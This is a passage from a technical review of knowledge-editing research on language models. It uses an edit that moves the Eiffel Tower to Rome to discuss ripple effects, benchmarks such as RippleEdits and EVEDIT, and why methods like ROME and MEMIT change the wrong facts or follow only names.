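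"It was moved" calls for an update, which keeps the belief that the tower stood in Paris in 1889, while "it was always in Rome" calls for a revision, which drops that belief. The other two readings call for neither, because supposing that Eiffel had built in Rome changes no beliefs about the actual tower, and learning that a Roman structure has the same name adds a belief about a different structure.

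Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, think the usual contrast between static and changing worlds is somewhat misleading. Revision depends on sentences keeping the same truth value over time. "The block is on the table" can be true today and false tomorrow, but adding a date, as in "At time 0 the block is on the table", fixes its truth value. They show that if every sentence carries a time, update comes very close to satisfying the rules for revision. The triple (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome) has no date, and adding one would remove much of the ambiguity about whether the tower was moved. "The Eiffel Tower has been in Rome since 2020" requires the relocation reading, while "The Eiffel Tower was in Rome in 1889" rules it out unless the move came very early.

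Even a well-designed model may not be able to work out the intended reading of an edit for itself. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* considers a bird called Tweety, which the knowledge base lists as having a broken wing, and new evidence that conflicts with this. Either the wing has healed or it was never broken, and in general the new evidence alone doesn't settle which. A system could adopt a policy such as update, which, as Friedman and Halpern point out, always explains an observation by a recent change. A model that followed this policy would assume that the tower had moved recently, but that reading would be the designers' choice, since the edit itself doesn't require it.

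### Choosing what to hold fixed

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, bring this problem into knowledge editing. They define the deduction anchor of an edit as the part of the model's current knowledge that is assumed true throughout the editing. The editing boundary is everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together. Write $\mathcal{K}$ for the model's knowledge before the edit, $\mathcal{E}$ for the edit, $\mathcal{A}$ for the anchor and $\mathcal{B}(X)$ for everything that follows from $X$. The editor should first find the old knowledge that the boundary contradicts,

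$$\mathcal{K}^D = \{p \in \mathcal{K} \mid \neg p \in \mathcal{B}(\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{E})\},$$

and then remove it, add the edit and draw the consequences:

$$\mathcal{K}' = \mathcal{B}\big((\mathcal{K} \setminus \mathcal{K}^D) \cup \mathcal{E}\big).$$

These formulas don't determine the anchor, and Liu and colleagues prove that two tempting ways of choosing it fail. In their example, an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo. The old facts "Tokyo is in Japan" and "The Eiffel Tower is in France" are both candidates for the anchor. Each is compatible with the edit by itself, but they can't both be true if the tower is in Tokyo.

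One policy is to have no anchor. Old knowledge is then rejected only if the edit alone contradicts it. The edit contradicts neither sentence, so both stay and the edited model has inconsistent beliefs. The model also can't infer which country the tower is in, because that requires the fact that Tokyo is in Japan. The opposite policy is to anchor everything that doesn't directly conflict with the edit. Liu and colleagues find this assumption implicit in the RippleEdits benchmark of Cohen and colleagues. Under this policy both sentences are in the anchor, so the contradiction is present from the start.

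The proofs cover every edit that contradicts some of the old knowledge and also creates this kind of conflict between old beliefs that are each acceptable alone. Liu and colleagues show that such an edit always has a workable anchor, but not that it has only one. Keeping "Tokyo is in Japan" puts the tower in Japan, while keeping "The Eiffel Tower is in France" puts Tokyo in France. The second result is geographically absurd but logically consistent.

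In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Liu and colleagues predicted that a language model given a contradiction would become less certain of both rival answers, because it can't put a high probability on both at once. They tested this by telling models that one city was near another city in a different country, then asking which country the first city was in. The models were less certain, measured by the probability of the most likely answer, than when they were asked the question alone. Certainty appeared to fall further in models that were better at reasoning.

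### Replacing the fact with an event

Liu and colleagues' solution is to describe an event instead of stating a bare fact. *Event-level Knowledge Editing* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also proposed editing events instead of triples. Liu and colleagues started from CounterFact, the collection of 21,918 false facts that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME. They used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to discard the edits that could not come about as future events and to write a short story for each of the remaining 15,157.

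In one story, Toko Yasuda is a professional violinist until 2023, discovers a passion for the piano in 2024 and prepares a solo concert for 2025. In another, Anaal Nathrakh, a band from Birmingham, moves to Philadelphia and takes up the local style. Both stories present the edit as a change in the world, so the facts from before the change stay fixed. Yasuda did play the violin, and the band did start in Birmingham. An edit that corrected a mistake about where the band began would need a different story.

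To test whether event descriptions help, the researchers asked LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model, related questions with either the bare fact or the event description in its prompt. They sampled five answers each time and averaged the log-probabilities to measure certainty. Answers were more certain with the event descriptions, both for this model and for two others. This isn't surprising, because the researchers had drawn the questions from the descriptions, which often contain the answer. When they drew questions only from the triples, which should favour the bare facts, answers were still more certain with the event descriptions. Neither comparison shows that the more certain answers were correct.

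They also introduced an editor, Self-Edit, which has the model write questions and answers about the event and then finetunes it on them. The paper's abstract reports a 55.6 percent improvement in factual consistency with Self-Edit, while its introduction reports "over 56.6%". The results support the introduction's figure. With 100 edits, the consistency score on text completion rose from 0.320 for the unedited model to 0.501, a relative gain of 56.6 percent.

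A clear description of an event helps little if the editing method can't use it. For single edits, the unedited model scored 0.324. ROME, which received the event as a set of triples, scored only 0.331, and Self-Edit scored 0.512. Putting the description in the prompt gave 0.726.

For every event, the description left one of the five questions unanswered, such as how many hours a day Yasuda practised, so the right response was "I don't know". Self-Edit did badly at recognising these questions. Its F1 score, which combines how many of them it caught with how often its "I don't know" was correct, was 0.269 on text completion and 0.308 on question answering, where 1 is perfect. This matters for the tower because several cells of the table are unknown or left to the speaker, and a model that confidently named a builder for another structure in Rome would be making one up.

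### Missing context and many possible worlds

Hase and colleagues illustrate missing context with an edit that puts the Space Needle in London, which is as open to different readings as the edit to the tower's location. Without a source, it is also unclear whether a model should accept an edit at all, since developers want a model to take their corrections but resist falsehoods from an untrustworthy user. Hase and colleagues observe that editing evaluations don't distinguish these two goals.

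More context doesn't always produce a single answer. Suppose a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They might both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, so it isn't clear what probability an edited model should now give to Obama being American. The philosopher David Lewis proposed looking for the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it isn't clear which world that is here. Ordinary edits raise the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, they could live in many other places, and if the Eiffel Tower isn't in Paris, almost anything could be on the Champ de Mars.

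### A test with an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues then built a setting in which the right answers are known. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata, an online database of facts, and generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about an invented world. The sentences expressed 100,000 facts using ten relations, some of which depended on others. For example, a person's place of education affected their likely occupation, and their place of birth affected their likely citizenship. The researchers trained a small language model (83 million parameters) from scratch on these sentences, and it memorised more than 90 percent of the facts.

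For comparison they used a Bayesian reasoner, which holds beliefs as probabilities and adjusts them by fixed rules as evidence arrives. It learned a person's school by counting sentences, and it worked out the person's occupation from the school:

$$p(\text{job} \mid \text{person}) = \sum_{\text{school}} p(\text{job} \mid \text{school})\; p(\text{school} \mid \text{person}).$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 percent of people from school A become politicians and 70 percent of those from school B do. If the reasoner is 95 percent sure that someone attended A and puts the other 5 percent on B, the chance that they are a politician is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.7, or 13 percent. After an edit that makes the reasoner 95 percent sure of B, the chance is 67 percent.

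The researchers prepared 5,000 test cases. They edited the Bayesian reasoner by giving it new evidence, either 1,000 extra observations or just enough to make the new fact at least 95 percent probable. They edited the language model by finetuning with a rank-one change to its MLP weights, then checked how often its top answer matched the reasoner's.

| Question | All edits, before → after | Edits that should change the dependent fact, before → after |
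|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96% → 100% | 90% → 100% |
| A dependent fact about the same subject | 93% → 76% | 97% → 1% |
| The same relation for another subject | 92% → 91% | 91% → 90% |

The edits worked and barely affected other subjects, but the model changed almost none of the related facts that should have changed with them. One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates was educated, from an institution listed as "scions" to San Salvador University. The Bayesian reasoner's best guess about Coates's occupation went from Hollywood producer to politician, but the language model's did not. The edits didn't even make the model treat the statement that the new sentence "is true" as correct, and an error score for true-or-false versions of the sentences rose from 0.40 to 0.52.

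Hase and colleagues tested only one editing method, and they acknowledge that a larger model might do better, since theirs lacked some basic logical abilities. The 1 percent also depends on what is held fixed. The formula leaves out what the training sentences said about Coates's own occupation. That is appropriate in the invented world, where a person's school determined how often each occupation appeared in the sentences about them. But in ordinary life, someone who learns that a friend went to a different university doesn't usually conclude that the friend has a different job.

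On the revision reading, the reasoner also treats an edit as further evidence about a fact that has stayed the same. Friedman and Halpern note that Bayesian updating generally assumes sentences whose truth doesn't change over time. If Coates had gone back to university late in life, Coates's old occupation might well have stayed the same.

### When an unchanged fact is an error

In a ripple test on a landmark, whether an unchanged related fact counts as an error depends on how the edit is interpreted. If an edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome but still connects it with the 1889 fair in Paris, a researcher can mark the second answer wrong only after deciding that the edit means the tower was never in Paris.

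Rome is still in Italy under all four readings, so an edited model that puts Rome in France has made a mistake. Italy is also a reasonable answer to "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" under every reading, as long as the question concerns the present and the situation that the edit describes. Asking for the country is therefore a good way to test whether an edit has spread, but a poor way to find out what the name now refers to. GPT-J's responses about a train to Rome and a tower opposite the Vatican have the same limitation, since they would fit a relocated tower, a tower that was always in Rome or a different tower altogether.

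Researchers could tell the readings apart by asking about the other rows of the table together and with dates, using questions such as where the tower stood in 1889, who first built it, and what is on the Champ de Mars today. They could also state the intended reading in the edit, as the event descriptions do, and accept "unknown" as an answer where that reading leaves a question open.

If a test checks only facts that a move wouldn't change, a shallow edit can pass for a relocation. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome leaves its builder, its original completion date and its part in the Exposition unchanged, and so does an edit that only swaps "Paris" for "Rome" in one type of sentence. It is more useful to test whether the model still puts the tower on the Champ de Mars, since a model that treated the tower as having moved should no longer do so.

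## How far edits spread to related facts

RippleEdits, a benchmark Cohen and colleagues released in 2023, is still the usual test of how far an edit spreads. Each edit comes with questions about facts that should change and facts that should stay the same.

### What RippleEdits asks

The edits are based on Wikidata triples and fall into three groups. The first has 2,000 edits that insert facts added to Wikidata after July 2022, which older models would lack. The second has 1,000 edits that change randomly chosen facts. The third has 1,000 edits that change facts about popular subjects, whose Wikipedia pages were among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month from 2020 to 2022. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 5,000, but the groups add up to 4,000.) The random and popular edits make facts false by replacing the object with one from another triple with the same relation, so France's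 capital might become London, but not a person or a river.

Cohen and colleagues wrote templates and rules by hand for 54 relations, and a program used them to generate about 19 to 27 questions per edit. The questions cover six criteria, which the researchers illustrate with an edit that gives Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The last column of the table applies the same criteria to an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome.

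| Criterion | Should the fact change? | Prince | Eiffel Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Yes | Prince is Carminowe's sibling | The tower is in Italy |
| Compositionality I | Yes | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | The mayor of the tower's city is the mayor of Rome |
| Compositionality II | Yes | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | The Jules Verne, a restaurant in the tower, is in Rome |
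| Subject aliasing | Yes | Prince Roger Nelson has the new sibling too | "The Iron Lady" is in Rome |
| Preservation | No | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | Doesn't apply, since the tower has only one city |
| Relation specificity | No | Prince's mother is the same | The tower's height is the same |

The hand-written rules specify which relations depend on which. If an edit changes someone's mother, for instance, the person's siblings, aunts and uncles should also change under these rules. The benchmark therefore fixes in advance what an edit implies, although the edit often doesn't determine this.

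Before scoring, the researchers drop every edit that failed and every question that depends on facts the model didn't know beforehand. For example, a model must be able to name the new mother's children before the test asks it for the subject's new siblings. A wrong answer therefore can't be due to a failed edit or to the model not knowing those facts.

The drawback is that each combination of model and editor is scored on its own set of questions. GPT-2 XL was tested on 29 percent of the questions about recent facts, and GPT-3 on 55 percent.

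### The results from 2023

Cohen and colleagues tested three parametric editors, ROME, MEMIT and MEND, on models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. The average scores, which ranged from 38 to 66 percent, are now mainly of historical interest, and they obscure large differences between criteria. For example, MEMIT on GPT-2 XL averaged 49.6 percent on popular subjects. It had perfect scores for aliasing and preservation but averaged 24.4 percent on the other four criteria, including 6.7 percent for logical generalisation.

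Results also depended on how well known the subject was. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8 percent for logical generalisation on random subjects and 5.5 percent on popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts are connected to them. The Eiffel Tower is very well known, so the lower score is probably the better guide to edits about it.

The "Imagine that" in-context edit did better overall. It beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) and by 29 points on LLaMA (7 billion). It also failed differently. The researchers sampled 200 failures for each combination of model and method and sorted them into three kinds:

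| | No effect (the old answer) | Abstaining ("unknown") | Noise (a wrong object or unrelated text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME on GPT-2 | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| In-context on GPT-2 | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| ROME on LLaMA | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| In-context on LLaMA | 11% | 71% | 18% |

When LLaMA failed after an in-context edit, it usually declined to answer. Declining is sometimes reasonable, since the edit alone can leave a related fact undetermined, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

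The "no effect" column probably understates how often an edit fails to spread. The samples apparently pool all the criteria, including relation specificity. That criterion requires the model to give its old answer, so failing it can never count as "no effect."

### Why relation specificity matters most for identity

On GPT-2, relation specificity was 34.4 percent with MEND, 37.6 with ROME and 39.1 with MEMIT. The filters had removed questions that the model couldn't answer, so an unedited GPT-2 would have scored close to 100. Editing one fact about a subject made the model fail on more than 60 percent of the other facts tested about that subject, even though the edit gave no reason to change them.

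Suppose a model's output places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and then in France. This is a failure of logical generalisation, but a person could make the same mistake while thinking of the tower in Paris, so it is of limited use as a test of entity identity. The compositional questions are also of limited use, because they partly test recall of facts about Rome or a restaurant.

If the model gives the tower a new builder, height and opening date, it changes the facts one would use to tell the tower apart from others. Little besides the name then connects the model's answers to the tower in Paris. On a cluster theory, this is direct evidence about what the name denotes. Even a causal-historical theorist could no longer cite the model's other answers as a sign that the name still refers to the same tower.

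However, a low score doesn't show that the model has acquired a different profile for the subject. If the question is who built a tower, "unknown" and the wrong builder both count as failures, but only the wrong builder suggests that the answer describes a different tower.

### Why edits change the wrong facts

ROME makes its edit before the model processes the relation. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues describe a case where ROME changes the citizenship of Marco Reus, a German footballer, to Britain, and the model's answers about his wife and other relations also shift towards Britain. In the paper's illustration, his club changes from Borussia Dortmund to Manchester United.

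The researchers measured this by asking about unrelated facts and checking whether the correct answer was still more probable than the edit's new object. After ROME edits, the correct answer was more probable in 41.1 percent of cases on GPT-2 XL, 48.5 percent on GPT-J and 53.6 percent on Llama-2 (7 billion parameters). The unedited models score 100 percent by construction.

Their explanation is that ROME edits the model at the last token of the subject's name, before the model has processed the relation. They repeated causal tracing with noise on the words for the relation instead of the subject. In GPT-2 XL, restoring activity at the last of those words recovered 2.23 percentage points on average, and no other position recovered more than 0.06. (On Llama-2 the effect was far smaller, at 0.06 points.)

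The paper's own editor, RETS, acts at the last relation token in a later layer. On GPT-2 XL, this raised the score on unrelated facts to 78.5 percent, but the edit carried over to reworded prompts less often than with ROME (71.5 percent compared with 96.4). RETS also needed an extra constraint to protect other subjects. Without it, only 35.1 percent of neighbouring subjects kept their own answers, compared with 76.0 percent under ROME. Editing at the relation instead of the name shifts the spillover from the subject's other facts to other subjects.

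**Over-attention to the subject.** *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports larger losses on a similar test. One edit puts the Eiffel Tower in New York, and a test prompt then begins "The color of Eiffel Tower is". Across 1,683 edits, the share of cases in which the correct answer was more probable than the edited object (New York in this example) fell from 79.7 to 11.9 percent on GPT-J and from 92.7 to 29.4 percent on LLaMA3 (8 billion parameters). After ROME edits to GPT-J, the edited object had an average probability of 48.4 percent on these unrelated questions, and the correct answer had 3.3 percent.

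The researchers traced much of the problem to attention. When an edited model answers a question, some attention heads (the parts of a layer that fetch information from earlier tokens) give far too much weight to the subject's name. Across questions, the size of this shift had a correlation of 0.62 with the probability of the edited object.

They then ran the edited model with the original model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers. This cut the probability of the wrong answer by 54.0 percent on one test and 89.6 percent on the other, which is much stronger causal evidence than the correlation. But attention doesn't seem to be the only cause. When they penalised the shift in attention during editing, the score on unrelated facts rose from 11.9 to 27.8 percent on GPT-J, still far below the unedited model's score.

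**Shared weights.** Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, ask why some related facts follow an edit and others don't. They compare the gradients of two facts. A fact's gradient lists how much the probability of its answer would change with a small change in each weight. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

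$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\left(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\; \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\right)$$

Here $q_x$ and $a_x$ are the question and answer for the original fact, $q_y$ and $a_y$ are those for the related fact, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. A small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient of $P(a_x \mid q_x)$ changes $P(a_y \mid q_y)$ by about $\eta\,\nabla P(a_x \mid q_x) \cdot \nabla P(a_y \mid q_y)$, which is large when the gradients are aligned and zero when they are perpendicular. This estimate does not depend on whether one fact follows from the other.

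Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B with ROME and MEMIT and found correlations of up to 0.85 between GradSim and how well related facts changed. Some of that correlation may reflect only whether the edits worked, since the data form two clusters, which the paper attributes to successful and failed edits.

After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". They also tended to give his main language as "Syria" instead of "Arabic". Qin and colleagues call this an over-ripple error, and they found that the edited fact's gradient was much closer to the gradient for "Syria" than to the one for "Arabic". GradSim was also low when an edit in one language failed to carry over to another.

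For facts that should stay the same, though, they found no significant correlation. GradSim may help predict whether the tower's country follows its city, but it does little to predict whether the tower keeps its builder, and the builder matters more for identity. The researchers also acknowledge that they haven't shown causation.

In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) predicted how much an edit disturbs another fact by comparing the two facts' hidden states at the last token of the subject's name. Across five editors and three models, this measure's rank correlation with the size of the disturbance was between 0.70 and 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. But two prompts that begin with "The Eiffel Tower" have identical hidden states at the end of the name, so the measure gives the tower's country and its height the same maximum score. It therefore doesn't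 separate facts that should change from facts that shouldn't.

An edit can also disturb how the model represents entities that the edit doesn't mention. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied this in an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in three rings, each with its own random order. The only facts were about position, such as which entity is two places clockwise from another. A small transformer trained on these facts learned them with 94 to 99 percent accuracy, and its hidden states formed visible rings.

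The researchers then used ROME to give an entity a false neighbour. If the false neighbour was one place from the true one, accuracy on facts in general fell by about 2 points. At two places it fell by about 67. They measured the distortion of the hidden states as

$$R = \frac{\lVert D_* - D_\varnothing \rVert_F}{\lVert D_\varnothing \rVert_F},$$

where $D_\varnothing$ holds the distances between all pairs of entities before the edit, $D_*$ holds them afterwards, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. $R$ rose from about 1.8 for an edit of one place to about 21 for two and 28 for four. In a separate set of edits, which corrected mistakes the model had made, distortion accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in lost accuracy ($r^2 = 0.905$).

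The same thing seems to happen in ordinary models. The researchers used MEMIT on LLaMA3 8B to insert false statements about the order of the months, such as that August comes eight months after January. The ring that the months form in the model's hidden states became more distorted as the errors grew, and the model did worse on a general reasoning test.

It is less clear what this result means for a real landmark. An entity in the artificial world is defined only by its place in the rings, so moving it changes everything there is to know about it, whereas the Eiffel Tower has a builder, a height and a history as well as a location. The result still suggests that an edit to the tower could also alter how the model represents the Louvre, and a test with questions only about the tower would miss that change.

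Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, looked for this kind of damage without writing new questions. They added random noise to the vectors for a prompt's words and compared the edited and unedited models' hidden states. On GPT-2 XL, the similarity was 54.1 after ROME edits and 67.7 after AlphaEdit edits, where 100 means no change. This suggests that ordinary benchmarks miss some of the disturbance, but a noisy vector may not correspond to any sentence or to a fact about a particular thing.

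### Results from 2026

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five older editors on GPT-J. On average, the editors correctly changed 62.5 percent of the facts that should have changed, but they also spoiled 64.7 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit made more of the required changes than ROME (66.8 against 60.5 percent) but also spoiled more of the facts that should have stayed the same (71.2 against 65.9 percent).

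Their own method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), plans an edit together with the facts around it. It first lists related facts that should change and facts that should stay. It then looks for a new value $v_i$ for each fact that should change, including the edited one, by minimising

$$\sum_i -\log \mathbb{P}(o_i^* \mid v_i) \;+\; \alpha\sum_i (1+d_i)\lVert v_i - Wk_i\rVert^2 \;+\; \beta\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\lVert v_i - v_j\rVert^2 .$$

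The first sum favors values that produce the right new objects $o_i^*$. The second limits how far each value moves from what its key $k_i$ currently retrieves, more strictly when the key resembles that of a protected fact, as measured by $d_i$. The third keeps two values close together when their keys are close, through the weight $s_{ij}$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the three terms. If the planned values still don't produce the intended answers, JNO does not make the edit.

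Huang and colleagues tested JNO on 839 popular edits from RippleEdits. The cells give logical generalisation first and relation specificity second, in percent:

| Model | ROME | AlphaEdit | JNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 51.4 / 39.0 | 60.4 / 31.8 | 65.6 / 58.8 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 52.6 / 37.5 | 60.4 / 43.6 | 67.3 / 65.6 |
| LLaMA3 (8B) | 53.8 / 36.1 | 60.5 / 55.7 | 72.1 / 72.4 |

JNO made 96.3 percent of the edits on LLaMA3 and refused the rest, and its scores include the refused edits. With refusals disabled, its relation specificity was still 66.5 percent.

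These results aren't comparable with those from 2023, because every method in the table received the list of related facts and edited them as well. If an edit directly places the tower in Italy, the model's answer of "Italy" isn't evidence that the new location has spread by itself. Editing the related facts is still a sensible way to build a better editor.

One of the paper's results also explains why relation specificity is so hard to protect. Let $r$ be the change an edit makes to the value that a key $k$ retrieves, and let $B$ be a limit on the overall size of the weight change. If the edit must leave a protected fact's value exactly as it was, then

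$$\lVert r \rVert \le B\,\lVert k\rVert\sqrt{1-d^2},$$

where $d$ is the cosine similarity between the two facts' keys (ignoring its sign). If the keys are identical, $d = 1$ and the edit can't change anything. The tower's city and height share a key whenever both questions open with its name, so the editor can only hope that later layers will extract Rome for one question and the old height for the other.

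Putting the new fact in the prompt avoids this difficulty, and it still tends to work better than editing the model's weights. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.8 percent on RippleEdits with retrieval, which looks up the relevant fact and adds it to the prompt. It scored 14.5 percent with ROME and 16.8 percent with AlphaEdit, which both edit the weights.

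Not every in-context method does well. Cao and colleagues tested IKE on 120 popular edits with LLaMA2-7B. IKE kept 86 percent of the subject's unrelated facts, against 53 percent for ROME, but got only 6 percent of the first kind of compositional question right and none of the second.

All of these 2026 RippleEdits scores come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) tested two larger open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Llama3.1-70B, on other benchmarks after teaching them new facts either in isolation or through background stories. Both models did clearly worse with isolated facts, especially on questions that required them to use the new fact elsewhere. This fits the earlier finding that descriptions of events work better than bare triples, and teaching through background stories resembles synthetic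 document finetuning.

### Three patterns behind one average

Models can get the same score after an edit and still suggest quite different things about what the name "Eiffel Tower" now stands for. For example, an edit might have ten related facts, five that should change and five that should stay. One model changes none of them and gets five right. Another makes all five changes but replaces the remaining facts with those of some other tower, so it also gets five right. A third gets a random half of each group right, which is also a score of about 50 percent.

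**An edit could leave the old profile intact except for one fact.** IKE's results on LLaMA2-7B look most like this, with high relation specificity and almost no composition. The small model that Hase and colleagues trained on an invented world also left nearly all dependent facts unchanged. It is natural to say such a model has one false belief about the original tower, or perhaps that it has learned one odd sentence.

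In the best case, an edit produces a coherent new profile in which everything that should change does and everything else stays, as one would want for a tower that had moved. GPT-3 with the "Imagine that" prompt came closest. On random subjects it scored 69.0 percent for logical generalisation, 83.3 and 89.7 percent for the two kinds of compositionality, and 100 percent for relation specificity. But the prompt only asks the model to suppose something, and GPT-3 did worse on popular subjects, scoring 31.0 percent for logical generalisation.

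A profile can also be coherent because it fits someone other than its subject. A British footballer who has a British wife and plays for Manchester United is plausible, but he does not match Marco Reus. RippleEdits would count the wife and the club as two separate errors, and its score would not show that they fit together.

The profile that parametric editors seem to produce most often is a disordered one. On GPT-J they made many of the required changes but corrupted most of the facts that should have stayed the same. Some individual errors, such as giving New York as a tower's colour or Syria as an actor's first language, can't belong to any coherent profile, so they don't describe a different tower or actor. Instead, the new object seems to turn up wherever the subject's name does.

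Even with separate scores for each criterion, researchers can't tell which pattern a given edit produced. A relation specificity of 50 percent could mean that every subject lost half its facts, or that half the subjects kept all their facts and the other half lost them all. To find out, researchers would have to compare all of a model's answers about one subject and check whether the wrong ones are consistent with each other.

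## Whether an edit follows the entity or only its name

Someone who hears that the Eiffel Tower has moved to Rome will say so whether a friend asks about the Eiffel Tower, *la tour Eiffel* or the tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built for the 1889 fair, provided they know that these are the same thing. If an edited model's answer depends on which phrase the prompt contains, the edit may belong to the phrase and not to the tower. Researchers can test this by reaching the tower in several ways:

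| Route | Example question | Answer if the edit follows the tower |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Where is the Eiffel Tower? | Rome |
| Alias | Where is the Iron Lady? | Rome |
| Another language | Où se trouve la tour Eiffel ? | Rome |
| Description | Where is the tower that Eiffel's company built for the 1889 fair? | Rome |
| New location | Which famous iron tower stands in Rome? | The Eiffel Tower |
| Old location | What stands on the Champ de Mars today? | Anything but the Eiffel Tower |

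The description must still fit the tower after the edit. "The famous tower in Paris" doesn't work, because the edit moves the tower to Rome.

### Informal tests of ROME

One researcher informally tested several of these routes, mostly on GPT-2 with a few tests on GPT-J. After a ROME edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model placed the tower in Rome whenever the prompt named it. But when the prompt started from Rome, the model wrote about the Colosseum, and when it started from Paris, the model still placed the Eiffel Tower there. The researcher swapped subject and object in many other examples, and the model always responded as if it had not been edited.

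Edits carried over little better to prompts that described the entity instead of naming it. After an edit that made English the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, the model still output "French" when the prompt identified the actress by one of her films. An edit about Jeff Bezos took effect every time the prompt named him but only partly when it used "founder of Amazon".

Another edit made the model say that cheese comes from cow's poop instead of milk. It had no effect on "fromage", the French word for cheese, but it did change the answers for some cheeses, such as cheddar, feta or gouda, under some prompts. Cheddar is a kind of cheese, so an edit to cheese should affect cheddar, but an edit to cheddar should not affect cheese. Yet an edit to "cheddar" shifted the model's probabilities for "cheese" even more than those for "cheddar".

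These tests used a small number of prompts, and the researcher warned that the results varied with the prompt and the edit. A model that had fully absorbed the edit could still mention the Colosseum, since it would be in Rome even if the Eiffel Tower were there too. The answer about Paris is better evidence, since a tower that has moved to Rome is no longer in Paris.

### Starting from the other end

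*Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) avoids the Colosseum problem by using relations with only one right answer in reverse. One edit makes Paris the capital of England. When asked the reverse question, "What is the capital of England?", the unedited model answers "London" and the edited model should answer "Paris". After AlphaEdit edits, LLaMA3 (8 billion parameters) gave the new fact 98.45 percent of the time in the original direction and 0.88 percent of the time in reverse. Most editing methods didn't even make the desired reverse answer more probable.

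Many landmarks share a city, so asking which landmark is in a given city has multiple right answers. For relations like this, Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by using yes-or-no questions. But a question like "Is the Eiffel Tower in Rome?" contains the tower's name, so it no longer tests whether the model can recall the tower when given Rome.

Models trained on "A is B" often can't answer "B is A" even when nobody has edited them, so a reverse failure after an edit isn't enough to show that the model has one tower in Rome and another in Paris. Putting the new fact in the prompt with IKE raised the same model's reverse score to 51.78 percent. The model can therefore often answer the reverse question when given the fact, although it may just be copying the answer from the prompt.

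### Why aliases do so well

Edits seem to carry over to an entity's aliases. In the RippleEdits tests, Cohen and colleagues found that at least 86.8 percent of answers under an alias followed the edit, for every model, editing method and group of facts. If edits applied only to one name, these scores should be close to zero.

The aliases come from Wikidata, and many share words with the original name, as "Prince Roger Nelson" does with "Prince". This could matter a great deal for ROME because GPT models process text from left to right. "Prince" at the start of the longer name therefore produces the same key as "Prince" alone, as long as the text before it is the same. The edited layer would then retrieve the new value at that word, and later layers could use it.

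The benchmark's filter helps too. An alias counts only if the model could already use it to find the old fact, which removes the aliases that it doesn't recognise or connects with something else. ("The Iron Lady" is also a nickname for Margaret Thatcher.)

High aliasing scores can therefore occur alongside the failures on "fromage" and the Darrieux film, since "fromage" shares no whole word with "cheese" and the film's title shares none with the actress's name. The second compositionality test in RippleEdits also refers to the subject by a description, as with Prince and Paisley Park Records. On GPT-2, the score on this test averaged 13.6 percent for MEND, 37.7 for ROME and 39.1 for MEMIT across the three groups of facts. These questions are harder because they take two steps, but the model had answered all of them correctly before the edit. It may have memorised some of those answers rather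 than first working out who the founder was.

*UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark whose questions can combine an alias, a reversed relation and several reasoning steps. Most editing methods did worse as more of these were combined. On Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), the score for facts that should follow from an edit was 51.4 percent after ROME edits and 51.8 percent without any edit. The unedited score is that high because the benchmark draws its facts from Wikidata and the model had already learned many of them.

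### Unedited models also depend on names

Even before anyone edits it, a model can give different answers about the same entity under different names. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions about each subject under different names, taken from Wikipedia's redirect pages. The open model Pythia-12B correctly identified David Guetta as a DJ but identified Jack Back, a pseudonym of his, as an actor. Sometimes models answered better under the less common name. Pythia-12B said that José García Castro played baseball, but correctly said that "Pepillo II", the same man, played soccer.

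In a preliminary test on Pythia-12B, changing only the name turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, in 23.7 percent of pairs. Spelling or punctuation changes did the least harm. Aliases and abbreviations did more, and initials such as "NYT" were especially hard.

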